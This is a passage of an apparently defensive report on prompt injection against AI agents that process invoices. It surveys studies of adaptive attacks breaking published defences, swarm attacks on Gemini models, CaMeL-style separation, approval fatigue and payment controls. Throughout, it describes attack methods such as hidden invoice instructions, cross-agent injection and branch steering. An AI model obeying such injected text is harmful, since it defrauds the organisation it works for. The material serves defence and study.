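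Fixed tests can also make agents look worse than they are. In *Indirect Prompt Injections*, Bhagwatkar, Kasa and colleagues (2025) found that the Agent Security Bench benchmark gave agents the attacker's tools even when the agents hadn't selected them, then counted any use of those tools as a successful attack. When the researchers let an undefended GPT-4o agent choose its own tools, the attack success rate fell from over 70% to about 9%. In AgentDojo, some injections replaced information the agent needed, such as the amount on a bill, so no agent could have finished the task.

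### Twelve published defences

*The Attacker Moves Second* (Nasr, Carlini et al., 2025) tested 12 published defences against attackers who could adapt. For each defence, the researchers picked the method they thought most likely to work, usually an automated one that proposed an attack, observed the result and tried again. They also ran a competition in which more than 500 people attacked some of the defences by hand.

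They broke all 12 defenses, most with a success rate above 90%, although the rates originally reported for the majority were near zero. Two mainly target jailbreaks, in which the user tries to get around the model's rules. The other ten deal with prompt injection, and the table gives results for eight of them.

| Defence | Method | Success of adaptive attacks |
|---|---|---|
| Spotlighting | Marks text by source | Above 95% |
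| Prompt Sandwiching | Repeats the user's request after the outside text | Above 95% |
| MetaSecAlign | Trains the model | 96% |
| Protect AI, PromptGuard and Model Armor | Classifiers | Above 90% |
| PIGuard | Classifier | 71% |
| MELON | Runs the agent again without the user's request and looks for the same actions | 76%, or 95% if the attacker knew the design |

The same defenses had also been tested on AgentDojo's fixed attacks, where the first two let through as little as 1% and MetaSecAlign let through 2%.

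People were better attackers than the automated search. On a selection of scenarios, the search succeeded in 69%, while hundreds of human competitors together succeeded in all of them. The human result does not measure how often a single attacker would succeed.

Nasr and colleagues assumed an attacker with a lot of computing power who, when attacking classifiers, could also see the classifier's score after each try. A criminal who emails a malicious invoice to a company wouldn't see that score, but three of the four classifiers aren't proprietary, so the criminal could run a copy and practise on it. The study shows that a determined attacker can get past these defences, but not how often a typical criminal would. The researchers still consider classifiers useful for stopping unsophisticated attacks.

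### Stronger models and stronger attackers

By autumn 2026, the models themselves had improved a lot. The security firm Gray Swan runs public contests in which people try to hijack AI agents, and attacks reused from those contests now succeed less than 1% of the time on recent Gemini models. In *Scaling Adaptive Prompt Injection Attacks with Agent Swarms*, Kurakin, Karande and colleagues (2026) asked whether this meant the problem was solved.

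The Google DeepMind researchers built 100 simulated scenarios in which the attacker had to make an agent use a tool unrelated to its task. In one, a user asks the agent to book a tutoring session, and the attacker wants it to record someone's blood pressure. The attacker was a group of 16 AI agents that shared what they had learned and had up to 320 tries in total at each scenario. The table shows the share of scenarios in which each model resisted every try.

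| Model under attack | Weaker attacker (Gemini 3.8 Flash), 150 tries | Strongest attacker (Gemini 4 Argon), 150 tries | Strongest attacker, up to 320 tries |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 4 Argon | 100% | 87% | 66% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 73% | 34% | 10% |
| Gemini 3.7 Flash | 70% | 31% | 6% |
| Gemini 3.6 Flash | 11% | 3% | 1% |
| Kimi K3 | 7% | 5% | 1% |
| GLM-5.3 | 7% | 1% | 1% |
| DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash | 3% | 1% | 1% |

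If the researchers had used only the weaker attacker, they would have reported that Gemini 4 Argon was completely secure. A test result therefore goes out of date, because criminals will be able to attack an agent that a company tested this year with next year's models.

The differences between the models under attack matter just as much to a company choosing one. Even the weaker attacker succeeded in at least 93% of scenarios against Kimi K3, GLM-5.3 and DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash, which anyone can download. A company that runs one of these models on its own computers for privacy would give up a lot of resistance to injection.

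The researchers turned off the filters that Google normally runs outside its models, so a real product should do better than these figures. They also chose harmless goals to test whether a model follows a stranger's instruction, not whether it recognises a crime. An agent that agrees to record a blood pressure reading might still refuse to empty a bank account. But the criminals behind the $88,000 invoice only wanted the agent to forward an email to a colleague, which looks about as harmless as recording a blood pressure reading.

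In a smaller test, Kurakin and colleagues attacked Gemini 3.6 Flash on 80 AgentDojo scenarios with the outside filters on. Within 25 tries, their method succeeded in 6 scenarios, compared with 2 for an existing public attack tool. That success rate is far below the 97% in the main test, but the smaller test also had a weaker attacker, fewer tries and openly malicious goals, so the difference can't be attributed to the filters alone.

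### What a hundred tries are worth

As with the criminal who sends fifty invoices, small chances add up. Against a defence that lets through 1% of independent tries, the chance of at least one success in 100 is

1 − 0.99¹⁰⁰ ≈ 63%.

The attacker reaches an even chance after 69 tries.

The table compares published results with what the formula predicts from the success rate of a single try, to show how far real tries are from being independent. The Decoder's *Claude Opus 4.5 resists prompt injections better than rivals* gives results from a Gray Swan benchmark. VentureBeat reports results from the February 2026 system card for Claude Opus 4.6, the document in which the developer reports its tests of the model.

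| Test | One try | Repeated tries | Prediction if independent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5, Gray Swan benchmark | 4.7% | 33.6% after 10 | 38% |
| Claude Opus 4.5, Gray Swan benchmark | 4.7% | 63% after 100 | 99% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 operating a graphical interface, no safeguards | 17.8% | 78.6% after 200 | Almost 100% |

NIST's tests had a similar result. Repeating each attack 25 times raised the average success rate from 57% to 80%. If the attempts had been independent, at least one would almost certainly have succeeded.

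The formula overestimates these results because some situations are much easier to attack than others. If each of 100 companies has a 1% chance of falling for each try, about 63 will probably have fallen after 100 tries at each. If one company falls every time and the other 99 never do, the average success rate for a single try is still 1%, but only one company will fall, however many tries the attacker makes. Real systems are somewhere in between. The success rate against Opus 4.5 reached 63% after 100 tries, the same as in the first example, although a single try was nearly five times as likely to succeed.

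The setting can matter more than the number of attempts. In a restricted coding environment, Opus 4.6 resisted all 200 attempts without any extra safeguards. When it operated a graphical interface, safeguards only reduced the attackers' success rate after 200 attempts from 78.6% to 57.1%. The coding result alone would therefore be a very misleading guide for a company that wants the model to process invoices on a screen. In a September 2026 system card, Anthropic described a later model, Claude Mythos 5.1, as its most robust yet on an external test of indirect prompt injection, but that ranking doesn't show how many attempts the model can withstand.

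An attacker who learns from earlier tries can do better than the formula predicts. The attackers in Agent Swarms broke Gemini 4 Argon in 13 of 100 scenarios within 150 tries. By the 320th try they had broken it in 34, compared with the roughly 26 expected if later tries had been no better than the early ones. With only 100 scenarios, part of the difference could be luck, but attackers who share notes would likely produce a difference like this.

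A defence can also hold for a long time against an attacker that learns, then fail suddenly. In *Evaluation of Prompt Injection Defenses in Large Language Models*, Deep, Emmons and colleagues (2026) had an AI attacker try to extract secrets, such as a login token, from a chatbot's standing instructions, in rounds of ten attempts. One defence, which repeated its security rules at the start and end of the instructions, had leaked only a trivial fragment after 25 rounds but leaked nearly everything in round 277. Four other defences that relied on the model or on screening its input failed just as abruptly, between rounds 39 and 247. A short test would have made several of these defences appear to work.

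If an attacker sends one text to many companies that use the same model and similar software, it will tend to work on most of them or on none. At a 1% success rate, emailing 100 companies yields one success on average, whether or not the results are independent. But if the systems are identical, there is a 99% chance of no successes and a 1% chance of 100.

Failed tries can also expose the attacker. Suppose each try has a 1% chance of success, and staff notice half of the failures and then block the attacker for good. The chance that the attacker ever succeeds is

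0.01 ÷ (0.01 + 0.99 × 0.5) ≈ 2%,

however many tries the attacker was prepared to make. Blocking someone for good is optimistic when a new email address costs nothing. Still, the calculation gives a reason to investigate blocked injections instead of silently deleting them, and it means that an unreliable classifier can be worth having if someone acts on its alarms. It doesn't help against an attacker who practises on a private copy of the system and sends only the version that works.

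### When the customer is the attacker

Most of these tests used general office tasks. *FinVault* (Yang, Li and colleagues, 2026) used 31 simulated financial scenarios, including loan approvals, insurance claims and money-laundering checks. Each had a database that the agent could change, so the researchers could check whether an attack had caused a forbidden action instead of judging from what the agent wrote. They defined 107 weaknesses based on real regulatory violations and attacked each with eight techniques, for a total of 856 attacks.

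The attacks' average success rate ranged from 6.7% on Claude Haiku 4.5 to 50.0% on Qwen3-Max. These models are now about a year old or more, and the attacks were requests typed by the user, not text inside a document, so the rates don't measure how often a malicious invoice would succeed. They are more relevant to a bank or insurer whose customers talk to the agent directly, because a dishonest loan applicant is then both the user and the attacker. Training a model to trust the user more than the document doesn't protect against such an attacker.

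FinVault also shows that a single-try average can give the wrong ranking. Claude Sonnet 4.5 had a slightly higher average attack success rate than Haiku, at 7.4%. But at least one of the eight techniques worked on 26.2% of the weaknesses with Haiku, 20.6% with Sonnet and 86.0% with Qwen3-Max. Sonnet's failures were concentrated in fewer places, so it would be a better choice than Haiku against an attacker who tries every technique.

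Yang and colleagues report that insurance was the easiest area to attack on most models, and suggest this is because claims involve exceptions and discretion. However, the paper's own list of scenarios files the review of insurance claims under credit, so its comparison between business areas is hard to rely on.

The researchers then tested three guard models, which are classifiers that look for unsafe requests in general. LLaMA Guard 4 caught the most attacks, 61.1%, but also flagged 29.9% of honest requests. GPT-OSS-Safeguard flagged only 12.1% of honest requests but caught only 22.1% of attacks. LLaMA Guard 3 flagged 43.9% of honest requests and 37.4% of attacks, so a request it flagged was slightly more likely to be honest than one it let through. These false positive rates are rough because the test included only 107 honest requests. But if LLaMA Guard 4's true rate is near 30%, a bank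 that uses it and receives 10,000 honest requests a month would have to review about 3,000 of them by hand and would still miss about four attacks in ten.

### Defences that held up better

Bhagwatkar and colleagues' sanitiser is simply a language model with fixed instructions to remove any suspected injection from each tool result. With GPT-4o, it reduced the success rate of AgentDojo's fixed attacks from 57.7% to zero. When there was no attack, the agent completed 74.1% of its tasks with the sanitiser and 83.0% without it. On the same test, a classifier let through 8.0% of attacks, and the agent completed only 41.5% of its tasks. On a set of customer service tasks, the classifier blocked so much that the agent completed only 6.9%, down from 51.7%.

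The researchers also tested the sanitiser against an adaptive attacker, using AgentDojo's workplace messaging tasks. They began with the standard attacks, then tried a more deceptive set, and finally had a model with information about the defence revise its attacks over ten rounds. In total, 30% of the attacks succeeded. PromptArmor, a rival defence that removes suspected injections, let through 75.5%.

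A 30% success rate would be unacceptable for a system that pays invoices, but it is much lower than most of the rates Nasr and colleagues found. The two studies aren't directly comparable, because ten rounds gives an attacker few tries. The Agent Swarms results suggest that a stronger attacker with more tries would have succeeded more often.

Sanitisers also have particular difficulty with invoices. A sanitiser has to rewrite the document, so it could miscopy a digit of the account number. It also has to decide whether to keep a sentence announcing new bank details, which can be a lie without being an instruction. If it deletes the sentence, the company will miss genuine changes of bank, but if it keeps it, the $4,800 invoice gets through.

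Training may have more potential than the broken defences suggest. Nasr and colleagues point out that in earlier research on images, training made models robust only when developers generated new attacks during training. In *Defending against Adaptive Prompt Injection Attacks via Reasoning-enabled Task Alignment*, He, Wang and colleagues (2026) similarly trained a language model against a simulated attacker that was rewarded for variety, so that the model couldn't rely on recognising a few templates. They tested six adaptive attacks on two models. Each attack succeeded less than 10% of the time, and the average success rates were 2.92% on one model and 3.75% on the other.

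These are the best results against adaptive attacks for any trained defence in the studies here, and the models kept most of their usefulness. But most of the 12 broken defences had also done well in their designers' own tests. The results would be more convincing if outsiders with a large budget tried to break the defence and failed.

### Checking the output in ordinary code

In the chatbot study by Deep and colleagues, the only defence that prevented every leak was a filter made of a few lines of ordinary code rather than a model. It compared each reply with the chatbot's secret instructions and blocked any reply that contained part of them. The researchers report no leaks in 15,000 attacks. They describe six runs of 5,000, which would make 30,000, so the 15,000 may be the figure for each of the two versions they tested, the filter alone and the filter combined with every other defence.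 When they removed the filter from the combined version, 23 of 5,000 attacks caused leaks, none larger than a fragment.

An attacker may persuade the model to reveal a password, but can't persuade code like this to stop searching for it.

The perfect score is less impressive than it sounds, however, because the researchers measured leaks in nearly the same way the filter blocked them, by looking for exact matches. A reply that spelled the password backwards would have passed the filter and gone uncounted. Deep and colleagues acknowledge that both the filter and the leak measure would miss reworded or encoded secrets. Most of the researchers work for Swept AI, which sells security testing for AI systems. The attacks also came from the user, as in FinVault, so the study didn't test adversarial documents.

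The filter's task was also easier because the company knew the secrets in advance and the chatbot never had a good reason to reveal them, so the code only needed a short list of things to block. There is no such list for invoices. A genuine invoice and a false one may both produce the output "Pay $4,800", differing only in an account number that nobody has seen before. Code that looks only at the agent's decision can't tell which invoice is false, but it can enforce a rule that doesn't depend on judging the document, such as holding every payment to a new account.

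## What limits the damage once the agent has been deceived?

A rule that holds every payment to a new account works even if a fraudulent invoice deceives the agent. Other designs also assume that attackers will sometimes deceive the model, and restrict what a deceived model can do. These designs are much better at stopping an agent from doing an extra task for the attacker than at stopping it from doing its usual task with false information.

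### Taking tools away

Giving an agent only the permissions its task requires, which security engineers call least privilege, limits the damage without anyone having to judge whether a document is trustworthy. An agent that files invoices has to read the payables mailbox and add entries to a queue, but it probably doesn't need to send email or edit supplier records. If it can't send email, it can't obey the hidden request in the $88,000 invoice email to forward the message to payables. If it can't edit supplier records, the false account on the $4,800 invoice won't be in the supplier's record when the real supplier sends its next bill.

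In *Design Patterns for Securing LLM Agents against Prompt Injections*, Willison (2025) recommends a paper by 11 researchers on designs that deliberately prevent agents from solving arbitrary tasks. Willison reports the paper's principle that once an agent has taken in untrusted input, its designers must limit what it can do.

Meta's *Agents Rule of Two* (2025) offers a simple test. Within one session, an agent should have at most two of these properties:

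- It processes untrustworthy input.
- It has access to sensitive systems or private data.
- It can change things or communicate with the outside.

An agent that needs all three shouldn't work without supervision by a person or another reliable check. The rule builds on Willison's "lethal trifecta" but also covers harm inside the company, such as a changed bank account.

An agent that pays invoices by straight-through processing has all three properties. The company could let it read only messages from known suppliers, but that fails when a criminal has broken into a supplier's mailbox. The company can't withhold the accounting records, because the agent needs to match the invoice against them. The remaining option is to restrict the agent's power to pay. The agent could prepare each payment, and a person or separate software could release it.

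Meta says the rule doesn't cover an agent's ordinary mistakes or "lower consequence" results of prompt injection, such as misinformation in an answer. But in a payables department, a wrong account number in a prepared payment can be enough for a fraud to succeed.

### A plan that the document can't change

A more ambitious design lets the agent keep its tools but prevents the document from determining how the agent uses them. In *The Dual LLM pattern for building AI assistants*, Willison (2023) proposed dividing the work between two models. In 2025, researchers at Google DeepMind and ETH Zurich published CaMeL (Capabilities for Machine Learning), a working system that develops this idea.

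Suppose a clerk asks a CaMeL agent to pay the packaging supplier's latest invoice. A planning model writes a short program based on the request and a description of the available tools. The program finds the invoice, gets the amount and the account number, and makes the payment. The planning model is never given the invoice, so nothing on the invoice can add a step to the program.

Ordinary software, called the interpreter, then runs the program. When it reaches the invoice, it passes the text to a second model, which has no tools and must return the amount and account number in a fixed format. An instruction in the invoice may deceive this second model, but the model can only return a wrong value.

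The interpreter attaches a record to every value, listing where the value came from and who may read it. A value calculated from other values inherits their sources, so if the program adds tax to the invoice total, the result still counts as coming from the invoice.

Before each action, ordinary code checks these records against the company's policy. Nikolaou, Eckhoff and colleagues (2026), in *CaMeLoT*, give an example of a policy for payments, which in simplified form is

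pay ⇒ ¬(recipient untrusted ∨ amount untrusted).

The agent may pay only if neither the recipient nor the amount came from an untrusted source. A similar rule about who may read the data could stop the agent from emailing the supplier list to someone who isn't allowed to see it.

CaMeL limits the damage without having to recognise an attack, as a classifier must. Its planning model writes the program before the agent reads the document, so an instruction hidden there can't add a step, however it is worded.

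### What the separation costs

*Adaptive Evaluation of Out-of-Band Defenses Against Prompt Injection in LLM Agents* (Narisetty, Kore and colleagues, 2026) summarises CaMeL's original results on AgentDojo. CaMeL completed 77% of tasks under attack, compared with 84% for an undefended agent, and none of the injections it was designed to stop succeeded. It used about 2.8 times as many tokens, the pieces of text that model providers charge for. *Operationalizing CaMeL* (Tallam and Miller, 2025) gives a completion rate of 67%, perhaps from an earlier version of the research.

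Later tests found that CaMeL caused a much larger drop in task completion. *MetaPI* (Wang, Xiang and colleagues, 2026) added adaptive attacks to two existing tests, AppWorld (everyday app tasks) and Terminal-Bench (command-line work). *Beyond Instruction Override* (Zhang, Bertran and colleagues, 2026) introduced 90 cases about office work, software projects and marketplace disputes. The table compares agents with and without CaMeL, and the completion rates are for tasks with no attack.

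| Test | Attack success, undefended | Attack success, CaMeL | Tasks completed, undefended | Tasks completed, CaMeL |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AppWorld (Wang and colleagues) | 50.0% | 0% | 82.5% | 33.7% |
| Terminal-Bench (Wang and colleagues) | 44.4% | 0% | 82.2% | 0% |
| Zhang and colleagues' cases | 17.0% | 1.3% | 95.3% | 13.3% |

On Terminal-Bench, no attack succeeded against CaMeL, but it also completed no tasks, so the result doesn't show that it can protect a working agent. Wang and colleagues add that the attacks failed partly because they were difficult to deliver to CaMeL.

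Most of the lost work seems to occur because the plan is fixed in advance. Peters-Gill, Semler and colleagues (2026) found in *Can CaMeLs Talk?* that tasks often failed because they needed another step that became apparent only after the agent had seen some data. If an invoice refers to a credit note in an earlier email, an ordinary agent can find it, but a CaMeL agent can do so only if its plan allowed for credit notes.

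Better models plan better, so CaMeL tends to reduce their performance less. In Peters-Gill and colleagues' test on industrial maintenance tasks, CaMeL reduced task completion by an average of 21.6 percentage points across five models, but by only 13.4 points for the two strongest, Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.5. The much larger losses in the table come from different tasks and mostly from weaker or older models. In *CaMeLs Can Use Computers Too* (2026), agents that operate a computer through its screen, where the next step depends heavily on what appears, retained at most 57% of their performance.

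CaMeL should be better suited to routine invoices than to these tests, because the steps for processing an invoice hardly vary. Tallam and Miller suggest saving safe plans for common requests, so a company could inspect one plan for paying an invoice and reuse it. They also warn that someone has to write and maintain a policy for every tool, which is difficult at a company with hundreds of tools.

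### Where untrusted text gets back in

CaMeL protects one agent at a time. Peters-Gill and colleagues built a team of three CaMeL agents: a coordinator, an agent that read a database of job applicants, and an agent that sent messages. They asked the team to send a colleague a summary of the applicants, and planted an instruction in the database. The plan didn't change, but the coordinator copied the summary into its request to the messaging agent. That agent treated the whole request as coming from its user, so it planned an extra step and emailed the applicants' details to an outside address.

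Claudius made a similar mistake when it passed the forged board minutes to Seymour Cash. The same thing could happen in a payables department if one agent reads invoices and sends notes about them to another agent that makes payments.

Across five models, attacks on teams of agents succeeded 12.9% of the time without CaMeL and 0.2% with CaMeL on every agent. All the remaining successes crossed from one agent to another. A version of CaMeL that also kept instructions and data separate between agents stopped them all. However, the attacks were fixed, and GPT-5.5 resisted every one even without CaMeL.

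CaMeL also trusts the user's request, so a clerk who pastes a supplier's message into it gives the supplier a way to influence the plan. Its records can miss indirect influence. Suppose the program sets an invoice's priority to "high" only if the invoice contains an overdue notice. The word "high" comes from the trusted program, but the invoice's contents determine whether it is used.

Narisetty and colleagues criticise researchers for testing most defences of this type only against fixed attacks, as they once did with filters. Narisetty's team ran a small adaptive test on Progent, which checks each tool call against a set of rules. Progent reduced attack success from 25.8% to 4.2%, and an attack designed to get around it did no better, succeeding 2.6% of the time. This is encouraging but weak evidence, because the team used one small model and one style of attack, and their company builds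 security tools of this kind.

### A false amount in the right field

If an invoice contains a hidden instruction to email the company's files to a stranger, CaMeL blocks it. The model that reads the instruction can't send email, and the plan for paying the invoice doesn't include sending files to anyone.

Now suppose the invoice asks for $9,800 for a $4,800 delivery. The plan requires the agent to read the amount, so the second model correctly reports $9,800, and the agent pays it unless a policy forbids using an amount from the invoice. The same applies to the bank account. *The Devil is in the Context* (2026) points out that a payment the plan expects can still go to an unauthorised account.

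Zhang and colleagues' cases are mostly of this kind. In one, an agent has to settle a dispute over a damaged item. The platform's order record allows a refund of $899.99, but the amount in the buyer's evidence is $1,074.99. The attacker wants the agent to settle the dispute as it normally would, but using the wrong amount.

Progent helped little here, with attacks succeeding 15.4% of the time, compared with 17.0% against undefended agents. Progent's own paper reported that it cut the attack success rate on AgentDojo from 39.9% to 1.0%. The results differ because AgentDojo's attacks mostly try to make the agent do something new, while a false refund uses a tool the agent needs anyway.

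CaMeL did much better on these cases because Zhang and colleagues gave it strict policies that required details such as an amount or a recipient to come from a trusted field. However, it completed only 13.3% of honest tasks in the same test. A company faces the same choice with its invoices. A policy that accepts amounts and accounts from the invoice lets false ones through, while a policy that rejects them means the agent needs another source.

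For the $4,800 invoice, the plan can take the price from the purchase order and the account from the supplier's existing record, and use the invoice only as a reason to pay. The money then goes to the real supplier. This doesn't work when a repair bill has no purchase order or when a supplier really has changed banks.

False information can also change which of the steps already in its plan an agent takes. If the agent plans to pay invoices for delivered goods and send the rest to a clerk, a false delivery date may be enough to get an invoice paid without going to the clerk. *CaMeLs Can Use Computers Too* calls this branch steering.

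Separating instructions from data therefore doesn't make the data true. A low attack rate can hide this, because some benchmarks don't count ordinary lies as attacks. Wang and colleagues, for example, don't treat a biller that changes the amount on its own invoice as an attacker, because a biller is entitled to set its bill. That is a reasonable definition of prompt injection, but a company that pays an inflated invoice still loses money. *Untrusted Content Masking for Web Agents with Security Guarantees* (2026) describes false values as a known limitation of designs that separate instructions from data, which developers usually address with stricter policies and by asking the user to confirm sensitive actions.

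### How often people refuse a bad request

Human approval is often the last control before an irreversible action, but it can fail too. The best measurement comes from programming. In Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026), 1,053 paid testers worked with a coding agent that asked permission before running commands. The researchers replaced one request in each session with a clearly dangerous command, and only 143 testers (13.6%) refused it. The refusal rate was about 17% early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more requests.

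If a company's other defences let through 2% of attacks and an approver catches 13.6% of those, the overall success rate falls only to

0.02 × (1 − 0.136) ≈ 1.7%.

A second approver with the same independent catch rate would reduce it to 1.5%, but in practice the second may assume that the first has checked.

Payables clerks could well do better than the testers did. The testers weren't working on their own projects, so they had little to lose, and a clerk may find an unfamiliar bank account easier to recognise than a dangerous command. Anthropic also published the study to support replacing these requests with an automated check, which blocked 89% of the same commands. Even so, a company that relies on its approvers to catch nearly everything should test them, for example by adding a few harmless fake invoices to their queue.

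In ordinary use, people approve 97% of Claude Code's permission requests. Most of these requests are harmless, so 97% isn't a failure rate. But people reject 39% of its plans. The difference suggests that they think harder about a few large decisions than about many small ones, though they may also reject plans for reasons unrelated to safety.

Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* uses the term "approval fatigue" for people's tendency to stop paying close attention to what they approve. Among Claude Code users, 62% have at some point bypassed approval requests or turned them off for a type of command.

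The company with 1,990 invoice exceptions a month has about 95 per working day. If one clerk handles them all, nearly half will come after the fiftieth. Tallam and Miller propose asking for approval less often. Their system would let an agent read ordinary data after a basic check and have it ask for a quick confirmation before changing the user's own files. Wire transfers and other irreversible actions would require approval with more than one proof of identity. They don't test this on CaMeL, but it would leave people with fewer and more important decisions.

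The company also has to make sure that the agent asks for approval when it is required. Nikolaou and colleagues' system checks every path through a CaMeL plan before the plan runs, and can reject a plan in which the agent might act without a required approval. It also sometimes rejects safe plans.

### What the approver sees

If an approver reads only the agent's summary, whatever deceived the agent can deceive the approver too. *The Verifiable Action Card* (2026) gives the example of a web page that labels a money-transfer button as saving a draft. The agent's request for approval repeats the label, so the reviewer approves. The same reviewer refuses when the request instead shows the transfer, the recipient and the amount.

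*Approve What, Exactly?* (2026) also compares approval based on the agent's own text with approval based on a trusted display of the action. It uses simulated approvers, so it doesn't measure how much a better display would help people. In one group of tasks, the attacks that still succeeded with the trusted display used web requests that the policy allowed without approval, so a better display could not have stopped them.

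Showing a clerk the original invoice is better than showing her only a summary, but a forged or split-view invoice can still look correct. She needs to see the account and amount that the payment system will use, next to the supplier's existing record. Software should take these details directly from the payment request, because a deceived agent might describe them wrongly.

### Payment limits and delays

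Limits on payments work even if nobody notices the deception. Suppose the agent can pay up to $5,000 without approval. The $4,800 invoice gets through, but a $48,000 one doesn't. As with small expense claims, the criminal therefore has a reason to split the fraud, here into ten invoices for $4,800. With a limit of L per payment, the loss can reach

L × n,

where n is the number of false payments before someone notices. The company sets L, but the criminal has a lot of influence over n.

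A limit on the total is harder to get around. Suppose the agent can pay at most C dollars a day to all recently added accounts combined, and someone notices the fraud after T days. The loss is at most C × T, however the criminal divides the invoices. If C is $10,000 and the real suppliers complain after 30 days, the company can still lose $300,000, so the limit needs to be close to what the company normally pays to new accounts.

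Counting all new accounts together matters because a criminal may have several. Showing approvers related payments together also helps. *When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow* (2026) includes an approval screen that links each request to earlier actions and their combined consequences. On such a screen, a tenth payment of $4,800 would appear as part of a $48,000 total.

A lower limit also sends more honest payments to the approvers, who may then pay less attention to each one.

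Delays give people time to cancel a payment. If the company holds each payment to a new account for D days, and D is shorter than T, the maximum loss becomes

C × (T − D).

A three-day hold is valuable mainly because it gives someone time to contact the supplier. If they discover the fraud, the company can cancel every payment before the money leaves. Without that check, the hold only reduces the $300,000 in the example to $270,000, which hardly justifies the delay. To avoid annoying honest suppliers, the company can limit the hold to the first few payments to each account.

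### Undoing and tracing the damage

A company can give an agent more freedom with reversible actions. It can restore a supplier's old bank details in seconds if the software has kept them. A bank transfer is much harder to reverse, even with the FBI's help.

However, a reversible action can lead to an irreversible one. An agent may save a false account number today and pay it next week. Tallam and Miller suggest labelling every value that comes from an uploaded file and keeping those values out of irreversible actions unless someone grants an exception. This protects supplier payments only if the label stays with the account number when the agent saves it. Otherwise, next week's payment will seem to use a trusted company record.

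The same labels make logs more useful. *From Agent Traces to Trust* (2026), a survey of ways to trace what agents do, stresses that untrusted data can cause harm by influencing an action, even when the content looks harmless. A log entry with only "paid $4,800" doesn't show that influence. If the entry also records that the account number came from an attachment received on the ninth, the company can find every other payment and supplier record that used the same file.

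Logs can shorten T if someone reads them, but they don't stop the first payment. The company should keep the logs where the agent can't change them, since an attacker who controls the agent could use it to remove the evidence.

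## Which checks against outside records defeat a convincing document?

To find out whether an invoice is false, a company has to compare it with information that the sender doesn't control. Payment limits and delays only reduce the cost of a false invoice. The comparison doesn't depend on how the document looks, so it works as well against a perfect forgery as a clumsy one. Each check tests only one claim, so a company usually needs several.

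### The order and the delivery

The three-way match would stop the fake ServiceNow bill, because the company has no order for the subscription. It would also stop a $9,800 invoice for the $4,800 delivery and a second invoice for a delivery the company has already paid for.

The match is only useful if the buyer's own staff created the order and delivery records. If the agent accepts a delivery note attached to the invoice, it is comparing two documents from the same sender. Arun Chauhan describes to ICAEW how criminals exploit this mistake with invented email threads. When the payables team questions an invoice because it has no record of the work, the criminal replies with a thread in which someone appears to agree the price. The team should instead ask the colleague who supposedly ordered the work, using contact details from the company's own directory.

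The same question is the best substitute when a repair or legal bill never had a purchase order. A company can also require approval before the purchase, which gives the agent a record to check the bill or receipt against later. Accounting Today's *How to tackle the rise of AI-generated receipts* recommends this for significant employee expenses. Prior approval would be too slow for urgent repairs and too much trouble for small purchases.

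A dishonest employee can defeat the match by creating a false order and recording a false delivery, unless the company assigns these two jobs to different people.

### The supplier's record

The match doesn't cover the bank account, so the agent also compares the account on the invoice with the one in the supplier's record. If the company pays only the stored account, a criminal can't redirect a payment by listing a false one on an invoice and would have to get the record changed.

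The Association for Financial Professionals (AFP), an American body for corporate finance staff, surveyed 465 of them in January 2026. One respondent to AFP (2026) described a criminal who took over a key supplier's mailbox and sent false invoices, which went through every approval step. The criminal also asked to change the supplier's bank account, and someone entered the new account before the treasury department could confirm the change. Software could prevent this by storing a new account as a proposal and blocking payments to it until someone has verified it.

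Once a false account is in the record, checking invoices against the record helps the criminal, because every later false invoice with that account matches. Rechecking stored accounts can catch the false one, but Trustpair's *AI Fraud Outpaces Human Defenses* reports that only 32% of companies validate suppliers' accounts continuously or in real time, and 13% have no validation process at all. Trustpair sells software for this, so it has a commercial interest in reporting that few companies do it.

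Phone numbers and email addresses need the same protection as bank account details. If an agent accepts a new phone number for a supplier in March, a call to the "number on file" in April may reach a criminal.

### Calling the supplier

When a supplier asks to change banks, the usual check is a phone call. In the 2026 AFP survey, 94% of organisations verified transfer requests by calling an authorised contact on a number from official records. Of those organisations, 63% rated the practice very effective, a higher share than for any of the seven other measures in the survey, and none rated it ineffective. These ratings are opinions and don't measure how many frauds the calls stopped.

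Having a policy also doesn't guarantee that staff follow it. AFP (2025) found that only 66% of organisations with policies against business email compromise had fully implemented them. In one case, payables staff skipped the controls when a fake email asked them to change a bank account. The company wired money to criminals, and its bank took several weeks to get it back from China.

Staff at another company called to verify the new account, but they used the number in the fraudulent email. The criminal presumably answered and confirmed the change. Luckily, the company's system failed to update the details correctly, so the payment went to the right account. When the criminal asked for the money again, the company sent a wire transfer, which came back because the criminal's account couldn't accept wires. The company spoke to its real client only after the wire was returned.

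A check is evidence only if a false request is less likely to pass it than a genuine one. In terms of odds,

odds of fraud after the call = odds before × P(confirmed | false) ÷ P(confirmed | genuine),

where the two probabilities are the chances that the person who answers confirms a false request and a genuine one. Suppose a company gets 50 requests a month to change bank details, five of them false, so the odds of fraud are 5 to 45, or 1 to 9. If staff call the number in each request, criminals confirm the false ones and suppliers confirm the genuine ones. Both probabilities are 1, and the odds are still 1 to 9 after 50 calls. If staff use numbers already on file and only 5% of false requests get through by mistake, the odds fall to 1 to 180.

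The same is true of a web address, a QR code or a link to a "supplier verification portal" in the document. An agent is especially likely to use the document's number because it is already in the text the agent is reading. Searching the web for another number isn't safe either, because criminals have pushed fake sites up the search rankings for agents to find. Ordinary code should take the number from the supplier's record as it stood before the request arrived. For a new supplier, which has no such record, the company needs a contact from the employee who chose the supplier or from an official register.

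Criminals can also clone voices, and Ian Pay of ICAEW says a few seconds of audio can be enough. In the AFP surveys, 7% of organisations that had experienced payment fraud in 2025 reported a deepfake attempt, up from 5% the year before. A cloned voice is most useful to a criminal who phones the company. If the clerk hangs up and dials the stored number, the call should reach the real supplier, unless the criminal has changed the number in the record or taken control of the phone line. Some companies also agree a passcode with the supplier in advance, which has to stay out of email because a criminal who has taken over the mailbox will find it there.

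At $36 an hour, a ten-minute call costs $6, so calling about all 50 requests would cost $300 a month. Preventing one $4,800 fraud would pay for more than a year of calls. Delays may be a bigger problem than the expense, since when a supplier doesn't answer, the company has to hold the payment or send it to the old account.

### Asking the bank who owns the account

A bank name check is faster. Kirchmann's *Verification of Payee* explains that the payer gives the payee's name and account number to its own bank, which passes them to the payee's bank. That bank compares the name with the one on the account and returns a match, a close match or no match, though sometimes there is no answer. Worldline's *Verification of Payee is now live in the Eurozone* reports an average response time of 0.7 seconds.

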